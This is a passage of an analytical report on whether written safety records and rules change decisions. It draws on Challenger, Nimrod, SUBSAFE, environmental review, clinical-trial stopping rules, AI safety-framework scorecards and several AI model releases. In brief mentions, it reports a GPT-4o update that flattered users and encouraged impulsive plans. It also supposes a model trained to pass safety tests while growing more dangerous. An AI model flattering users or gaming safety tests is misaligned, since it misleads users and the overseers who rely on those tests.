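In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, responded by imposing a "launch constraint". Under NASA's definition, this should have stopped launches until engineers solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and he did so for each of the next six flights. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the pre-flight review. He imposed the constraint because of damage to a nozzle joint, and placed none on the type of joint that later failed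 on Challenger.

In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem reports, although it had not finished designing a repair. When the commission asked a Thiokol manager why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, NASA staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. As a result, Challenger flew with no waiver on record.

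NASA required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management. But according to the Rogers Commission, neither the shuttle programme's manager nor the official above him knew about the constraint or the six waivers. The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying in such cold weather. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. The Rogers Commission notes that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

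Before Challenger launched with its booster joints at about 31°F, NASA already had the data to see the danger. The joints had suffered heat damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the commission chose the cut-off after seeing the data. The managers had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

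The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time they found unexpected damage, they analysed it, wrote down why it was acceptable and then treated it as normal on the next flight. Vaughan calls this "the normalization of deviance". NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes the same process in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank hit its wing.

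The commission was harsher and wrote that managers accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". On either account, requiring another memo of the same kind would probably not have helped, because staff had come to accept the damage through these memos. The earlier flights were also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, 24 successful launches are compatible with a disaster rate as high as one in eight.

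A better rule would have made each waiver harder to obtain than the last, for example by requiring Mulloy's superior to approve a second consecutive waiver. That requirement would have applied however Mulloy judged the risk. The Pentagon's practice of sending larger risks to more senior officials would have helped only if he had rated this one as large.

NASA did not solve the problem after Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the agency's new safety office had no direct authority, and that safety work still depended on other programmes for funding. Over 22 years, managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a newspaper's count of 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as at the time of Challenger, and with that many in force, another would hardly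 have alarmed anyone.

### Nimrod and the assumption of safety

A safety case has to argue from evidence, so it should avoid some of these faults. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but on 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the aircraft's loss for the British government. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, but the safety case missed the most important dangers. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they had little reason to search hard for ways it might catch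 fire.

The review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concludes that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. The inquiry made that judgement with hindsight. A better safety case might still have missed the danger, or someone might have found it and accepted it, as NASA did with the O-rings.

In his speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety". The faults he listed included excessive length, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The name matters because a team asked to prove that an aircraft is safe will look for different things from a team asked to find out how it could crash. Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted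 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority.

### SUBSAFE and the burden of proof

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, requires evidence of safety before a submarine goes to sea. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard.

Thresher's defects were also on record. It had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that inspectors had tested 145 of them during its last shipyard visit, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard, and the Navy believes that at least one of them burst.

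Under SUBSAFE, shipyards must produce "objective quality evidence", such as weld records and test results, before the Navy certifies a submarine. Work without records does not count, even if it was done well. The programme manager presents the evidence to the official responsible for technical standards and the safety office. Any of the three can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem.

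In the Navy's submarine programme, a programme manager cannot waive a requirement alone. NASA (2002) compared that programme with its own and found that the Navy granted few waivers. It also found the Navy's safety staff fairly well protected from budget pressure, because the rule was "no certification, no submarine". Certification also depends on regular inspections. If a crew misses them, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive unless headquarters approves an exception.

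The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, compared with about 13 at the earlier rate. That submarine, Scorpion, was lost in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

This comparison cannot prove that SUBSAFE caused the improvement, because much else changed. The earlier period includes primitive submarines and two world wars. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines, or about one every six years, so the loss rate had already halved. Of those three, Cochino sank after a battery explosion and Stickleback after a collision. SUBSAFE is meant to prevent flooding through failed equipment and to make sure a submarine can surface if such flooding happens, so it might not have saved either.

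The size of the fleet also matters, because fewer submarines at sea means fewer that can sink. A stronger study would count losses from flooding per year at sea and compare certified submarines with similar uncertified ones. But once the Navy had adopted the programme, it could hardly leave half the fleet uncertified for comparison.

Even here, written rules were not enough. Sullivan describes how reviewers in the mid-1980s found that staff had become complacent and were beginning to treat standards as goals. The Navy had set up a separate audit office in 1985, and its audits helped expose the decline. The Navy also teaches staff about past disasters every year, in training that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

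The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives another example of independent checking. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, verifies that rockets are ready before the US Air Force launches them. These launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The board credits the checks with greatly reducing engineering errors, but the failure rate may also be lower because the Air Force bought more reliable rockets.

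### Environmental review

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires federal agencies to assess the effects of their major projects before deciding whether to approve them, but it does not dictate the decision. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a permit for a ski resort that threatened a herd of mule deer. It said that NEPA would have allowed the Forest Service to approve the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, provided that it followed the procedure. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". California's SB 53 likewise sets no particular limit.

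An assessment can still change a decision. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. He argued that NEPA gave the agencies' environmental specialists more influence because outsiders could sue, and the specialists' colleagues needed assessments that would hold up in court.

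Nobody has a reliable count of how many projects the law has altered or stopped. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that government-wide figures did not exist even for the number of most types of review. Full environmental impact statements made up only about 1 per cent of reviews. Researchers have therefore relied on smaller studies:

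| Study | Design | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and Jones (1997) | Case studies of 40 British planning decisions | Assessments changed projects and their conditions more often than they led to refusals | Depends partly on what participants believed had influenced them |
| Bennon and Wilson (2023) | 355 large US energy and transport projects with completed federal studies | 28 per cent faced a lawsuit before construction | Leaves out projects that developers dropped earlier |
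| Breakthrough Institute (2024) | 387 NEPA cases in federal appeals courts | Agencies won about 80 per cent | Covers only disputes that reached an appeal |

The two American studies measure lawsuits, which are easier to count than changes to projects. A court that finds an assessment inadequate usually sends it back to the agency, which can improve the document and approve the same project again. Losing a case may therefore delay a project without changing it. An agency may also win a case because its staff had already changed the project, for example by moving a road away from a wetland.

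Such early changes are the hardest to study. Bradley Karkkainen's *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) points out that agencies often redesign a project to keep its expected effects below the level that requires a full assessment. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, developers drop 10 and redesign 30 for this reason. The other 60 go through a full assessment, which changes 6. A researcher who looked only at full assessments would conclude that the law affected 10 per cent of projects, when it affected 46 per cent.

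The error could also go the other way. Some developers would have changed their plans anyway because of cost or local opposition, and an agency may merely describe the effects more optimistically to avoid a full statement. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need similar projects not subject to NEPA, but there are few because the law applied to federal agencies across the country at once.

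Outside pressure may now be weaker. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an assessment should cover. If Taylor was right about the influence of lawsuits, specialists inside the agencies will find it harder to get their colleagues to listen.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the clearest rules for stopping, partly because they have to correct for a statistical trap. If a drug has no effect, a test at the usual 5 per cent level will wrongly suggest one 5 per cent of the time. If the researchers check five times as results come in, and stop at the first positive result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14 per cent, as Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. (Five separate experiments would give 23 per cent, but here each check includes the earlier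 data.)

In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used correction that requires very strong evidence early in a trial, when a few chance events can sway the result. Let *z* be the observed difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. With five equally spaced checks, researchers stop the trial at check *k* only if the absolute value of *z* exceeds 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

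| Check | Share of data collected | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The overall false-positive rate is then 5 per cent. A single test at the end would need a *z* of 1.96, so the researchers give up little for the chance to stop early.

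In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring board reviews the results and recommends whether to continue. Its members are doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial and have no stake in the drug. They see the results for each group, while the investigators do not. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees.

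People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether the drugs saved lives. In April 1989 the trial's safety monitoring board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide because more patients were dying on those two drugs than on a placebo.

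Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The difference gives a *z* of about 4, which would cross every O'Brien-Fleming boundary after the first, although CAST had its own boundaries. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until the researchers stopped that too in 1991 because of early deaths.

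CAST is stronger evidence than the submarine record because random assignment showed that the drugs caused the deaths, and the trial demonstrably stopped in response. How much the written boundary mattered is less clear, since a competent board would probably have stopped the trial at such a difference without one. The boundary probably matters more in close cases, where a sponsor hoping for success could otherwise argue for one more look at the data.

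CAST is also evidence against relying on proxies. It tested only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so a doctor monitoring their heartbeats would have thought the treatment was working.

Researchers can still evade a rule that nobody checks. Since the 2000s, they have had to register most trials publicly and name the main outcome in advance. Among large heart trials funded by the same institute, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing whichever outcome looked best, although it is also harder to improve on treatment that is already good.

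Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans. In 58 of them, outcomes were missing or had been added without explanation. The team wrote to the journals about each one, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The plans were public, but editors had not made authors follow them.

### When records changed decisions

The cases differ in who could refuse, what evidence that person needed and how easily someone could make an exception.

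| Case | Who could refuse | Evidence needed to proceed | Exceptions | Outside enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Launch officials, who did not know of the constraint | A reason to accept the latest damage | Waived by the project's own manager, six times running | None that reached the decision | Flights continued |
| Nimrod | The ministry | A safety case that assumed safety | Not the main problem | No independent airworthiness authority | The case missed the main dangers |
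| SUBSAFE | Three separate officials | Records of work and tests | Few; technical authority must approve | Separate audits, though within the Navy | Far fewer losses, cause unproven |
| Environmental review | The agency that wants the project | A written assessment | Most projects need no full statement | Courts, on procedure only | Some projects changed, number unknown |
| CAST | The sponsor, advised by an independent board | Results from randomised groups | Boundaries guide the board's judgement | Ethics committees and regulators | Trial stopped |

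Records seem to have mattered most where someone outside the project examined the evidence and could stop the work or make it very awkward to continue. The table cannot show which condition had the most effect, because the conditions tend to occur together and these are famous cases, several chosen because of a disaster. Nimrod is an exception because its independent adviser did not prevent a bad safety case. Independence probably helps only if the adviser looks for danger and can refuse to sign.

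An AI developer could copy much of this by refusing to release a model until the evidence is complete, making waivers expire after one use, and giving a separate official the power to stop a launch. But three features that helped in the older fields are mostly missing from frontier AI.

The first is a stable system. A drug is the same molecule throughout a trial, and the Navy can inspect a submarine against the same drawings for decades. But developers replace AI models or give them new tools every few months.

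Repeated events are also missing where they would be most useful, which is for severe incidents. CAST recorded 89 deaths, enough to distinguish the drugs from a placebo within two years, but Model K's developer expects severe incidents to be too rare for it to check its estimate by counting them.

Finally, AI developers lack agreed measures. Doctors agree on whether a patient has died, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis. A developer that measures a proxy could also repeat the mistake that CAST exposed, by training a model to score well on a safety test while making it more dangerous in use.

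Ordinary AI deployments are in a better position. The hospital could freeze one version of its letter-writing model and randomly assign patients to letters drafted by the model or by a doctor. At five set times, an independent board could count the omissions in the drafts and compare the count with the boundaries above. But omissions should reach patients so rarely that the board would have to judge the final risk partly from errors doctors had caught.

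## Whether organisations keep the AI records they promise

Researchers who study AI records usually have to rely on what organisations choose to publish, which limits what they can find out. An inquiry into a submarine sinking, by contrast, can demand every weld record.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hospital's limit of 1 bad letter in 100,000 does any good. She can ask four questions:

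- Does a written policy exist?
- Is it specific enough that someone could tell whether staff had broken it?
- Do staff follow it?
- Has it changed a decision?

Reading a hospital's AI policy is enough to confirm that it exists and see how specific it is. Checking whether staff follow it requires the hospital's test results and signed decisions. Checking whether it changed a decision also requires working out what the hospital would have done without it. Most studies of AI records examine the text of policies. A few examine what staff do, and almost none can show that a policy changed a decision.

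### How specific the frameworks are

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), that promised to write one when they signed the Seoul commitments but had not published one.

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit group, published that study in December 2025, mainly to measure what the twelve frameworks commit companies to. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0 per cent if it didn't mention the subject to 100 per cent if there was almost nothing to improve. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative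 wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked the results.

Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. The gap between the top two means little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising OpenAI's score on one of them from 25 to 50 per cent would add about 0.4 percentage points to its total, so three such changes would put it ahead of Anthropic.

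The frameworks did best on go/no-go protocols, which set out who decides whether a model proceeds and on what basis. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent on this criterion, and six scored 75 per cent. But the median score for having a management risk committee was zero. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 per cent for its committee, though SaferAI's researchers disclose that their organisation helped to write G42's framework. OpenAI scored zero for a management committee but 90 per cent on a separate criterion for advisory committees, because its Safety Advisory Group only gives advice.

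A protocol for deciding is also weaker than a promise to stop. No company scored above 50 per cent for its commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down. All twelve companies scored zero for commitments not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though OpenAI has since partly addressed this in its terms with Apollo Research.

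These scores cannot show how a company behaves. A careless company with a good writer may outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A company also scores better for having a threshold, even one far too high to catch a dangerous model.

The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's score of 34 per cent partly reflects commitments that it dropped in version 3.0.

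### What companies did about their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

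The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not agreed to publish such evidence, and describing their security in detail might help a thief. Some high scores are equally doubtful. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and got the marks automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

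The scores also do not show that the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed next averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early mostly indicated that a company was already behaving well.

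The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they did to fulfil each promise, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise. Such reports would be useful, but companies will be tempted to present work they had already planned as a result of the promises.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. The highest possible mark is 4.3.

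Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+. The lowest three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. They also criticised xAI for having no procedure connecting its thresholds to its deployment decisions, which meant a model could cross a threshold without triggering any action.

The table compares the index with the two earlier studies for companies that appear in more than one of them.

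| Company | SaferAI: text of the framework, 2025 | White House promises: public evidence, 2024 | AI Safety Index: experts' grades, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2.28 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 77% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | 0.65 |

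Google and Meta score almost the same for what their frameworks contain, but Google scores much higher on the index, which also counts research, testing and harm to users. A regulator who used only one of these columns could misjudge either company.

Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Mistral did not, but it told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a fair objection to marking a developer down because customers can retrain its models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no framework, since Meta has released open models and published a framework.

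Axios also points out that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. A company can also lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, because one indicator gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and they cannot account for the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

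The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' reports and has to assume they are true. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. His statement is the closest thing the index has to evidence of a changed decision, and it comes from the index's own publisher.

The previous edition is now mainly useful for comparison. In December 2025, the index covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). OpenAI has since fallen from C+ to C, xAI and DeepSeek from D to F, and Meta has risen from D to D+. The newer edition adds two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some of these changes may reflect the new criteria. It also predates Anthropic's decision to delay a training run and the autumn agreements that let outside assessors into OpenAI.

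Outsiders may also have less information than before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic measure of what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The academics changed the criteria between the two years and added less open companies such as xAI, so the fall exaggerates any change in developers' behaviour.

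### Employers and governments that use AI

The law can require records, and officials can demand evidence that researchers never see, but few governments are ready to check much. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It concludes that most are better prepared in their institutions than in verification or accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Three schemes for organisations that mostly use other people's AI show how much depends on checking.

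New York City has enforced a law on hiring algorithms since July 2023. An employer that uses such an algorithm must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the algorithm. The summary compares how often the algorithm selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law does not require an employer to stop using an algorithm that scores lower.

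For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The share of covered employers that published an audit would be 60 per cent if 30 of the 391 used such a tool, but 6 per cent if 300 did. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either that an employer had broken the law or that the law didn't apply.

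The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Neither the department nor the auditors established whether any employer had changed or dropped a tool because of an audit.

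Canada's federal government has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for many automated decision systems since 2020. Officials answer questions about a system's purpose, data and effects, and the resulting score places it in one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Good safeguards can reduce the score by 15 per cent, so a system that starts just inside the third level can drop to the second and no longer need a person to make the final decision. The published form gives the answers and the level, so it discloses more about how an organisation uses its system than New York's summaries do.

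In April 2024, the researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian public bodies. At the time, the federal government had published fewer than 20 of these assessments. Many of the 303 tools did not need one, because they were older, belonged to other levels of government or didn't help decide anyone's case. Departments publish the final assessment but not earlier drafts, so readers cannot see whether officials redesigned a system to make it safer or only changed their answers to reach a lower level.

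US federal agencies publish far more entries, but each contains less information. In their 2024 inventories, they listed about 2,100 uses of AI and classed about 350 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. (The White House replaced that category with "high-impact" AI in 2025.) In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses of AI.

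Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the new safeguards to high-impact AI, obtain a waiver or stop using it. In January, *Wired* reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had listed Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, as both high-impact and deployed, although its impact assessment was unfinished. This was not necessarily a breach, because the deadline had not passed, but an assessment written after officers have started using an app cannot inform the decision to deploy it.

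The inventories also show when an agency has retired a system, but not whether it did so because of a failed test, a lack of money or a better product. A count of waivers would be just as hard to interpret, because an agency with none may have met every requirement or may have decided that hardly any of its systems are high-impact.

### Why the published records mislead

In all three schemes, the organisation that would bear the duty has a large say in whether it applies. A New York employer can describe its tool as one factor among many, and a federal agency can decide that a system's output is not a "principal basis" for its decisions. Some of these judgements are right, since a program that sorts applications by date shouldn't need an audit. But an organisation that judges itself outside the rules usually leaves no public record, so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

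Published records come disproportionately from organisations with the least to hide. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of the audits reveal a serious disparity. If a quarter of the employers with good results publish them but only one in twenty of those with bad results do, the public will see 15 good audits and 2 bad ones, and about 12 per cent of the tools will appear to have a serious disparity when the true figure is 40 per cent.

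Studies of AI developers have the same bias. SaferAI graded only companies that had published a framework. Giving a zero to each of the six signatories without one would have lowered the median score from 18 per cent to 13.5 per cent.

Openness can count against a company. OpenAI was the only developer in the AI Safety Index to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to internal use. Some outside testers finished only after many employees had started using the model, which the Future of Life Institute cites as a weakness. The other companies may have done the same or worse, but reviewers could not criticise them for it because they did not disclose this information.

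Regulators could reduce both biases fairly cheaply. Every large employer could file a short annual return stating whether it uses a hiring algorithm and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. Inspectors could then check a random sample, including employers that claim an exemption, and publish the results, good or bad. For AI developers, the return could list how many proposed deployments went to a safety review and how many the company approved unchanged, altered, delayed or refused. Investigators could use those totals to choose which decisions to examine, though the totals would not prove that the review caused each change.

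## AI release decisions and the part that written rules played

A count of refused or delayed deployments cannot show whether a rule caused any of them. But companies, employees and reporters have disclosed enough about a few AI releases for outsiders to look for the cause.

### Five tests of influence

A written rule probably influenced a decision if the case passes five tests:

- The rule existed in writing before the decision.
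- The company cited the rule when it decided.
- The decision cost the company something.
- Staff or outsiders confirm the company's account.
- Other explanations fit the facts less well.

The timing test excludes rules that a company wrote to describe a choice it had already made. The company must also have given something up by following the rule, which excludes cases where it held back a product that didn't work yet. Confirmation is necessary because companies want people to think they follow their own policies.

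The last test is the hardest to pass because a company may delay a model for other reasons, such as a security incident, a shortage of computing capacity, fear of a lawsuit or a wish for good publicity. A delay is stronger evidence that a rule was effective when the company had little other reason to delay. For example, a company with an effective rule might delay a dangerous model nine times in ten, while a company without one might delay it six times in ten because the same test results alarmed it. Someone who started with even odds that the rule was effective should then raise the chance only to 60 per cent after seeing a delay (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If the company without an effective rule would delay just one time in ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

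The same tests apply when a company goes ahead with a launch. If nobody cited a rule or gave anything up to obey it, the rule probably had no influence.

### Launches that went ahead

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve such releases, but the board had not approved this test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode in Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). He said he had been told that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

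Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used OpenAI's models. It later acknowledged that a small test had used an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had reviewed it only afterwards. Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's directors heard about the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

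The rule requiring the safety board's approval was clear and already in place, but Microsoft could deploy the model without that approval. A technical lock that only the board could open would have made the rule much harder to skip.

In 2023 Google told the White House that it would publish reports on important new models, and it made further promises of openness at the Seoul AI summit. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published the first model card, a short summary of the model and its tests, 22 days later. A fuller report came out at the end of April. Google explained that the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

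Neither promise set a deadline or clearly exempted experimental releases, so both sides had an argument. But people were already using the model, even if Google called it experimental. Google later disclosed in a technical report that the model had reached an early-warning level for hacking, though not the critical level, and outsiders could have used that information in March.

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it had no rule that covered a warning from some expert testers. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. The expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency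 to flatter and agree with users.

OpenAI launched the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after it had encouraged some users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company admitted that overruling the testers had been "the wrong call". It promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could block future launches even if the metrics were good, a commitment that became relevant to a much more capable model the following year.

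### Claude Opus 4

The strongest evidence that a written rule influenced a release comes from Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its Responsible Scaling Policy required for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. In a small trial described in the model's system card, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had judged an improvement of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of five times a significant added risk. The company thought the result was too close to these limits to rule out the danger, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Obsolete quotes Anthropic's chief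 scientist, Jared Kaplan, on whether a user could try to make something like COVID with the model's help: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

The protections included security measures against theft of the model's weights and filters that block conversations about such weapons. An earlier research version of the filters had increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24 per cent, and filters sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. Despite these drawbacks, Anthropic did not have to give up the launch.

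Most of the tests suggest that the rule influenced this decision. Anthropic had required ASL-3 protections for such models since 2023, and cited the policy when it applied them. Users could see the filters, though not most of the security measures. Without the policy, the company would have had less reason to spend money on a danger that its own trial had not confirmed. Fear of a scandal could also explain the decision. OpenAI added similar protections to its ChatGPT agent two months later under its own framework, so either both companies' rules influenced their decisions or both companies were responding to the same danger.

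Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3's security standard eight days before the launch. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt objected that the change left out any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", and outsiders did not know how many employees had that access. The policy affected how Anthropic launched the model, but Anthropic may also have changed the policy because the launch was approaching.

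### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems before similar models became common. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later claim that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June.

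If that is right, this was one of the most expensive safety decisions any AI company has made. Yet Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its scaling policy had not required the restriction. The policy had thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated AI research, but none for hacking.

The case therefore shows that a company can restrict a model at great cost even when no rule requires it. Years of writing and applying the policy may have made Anthropic's staff more cautious, but outsiders can't test that.

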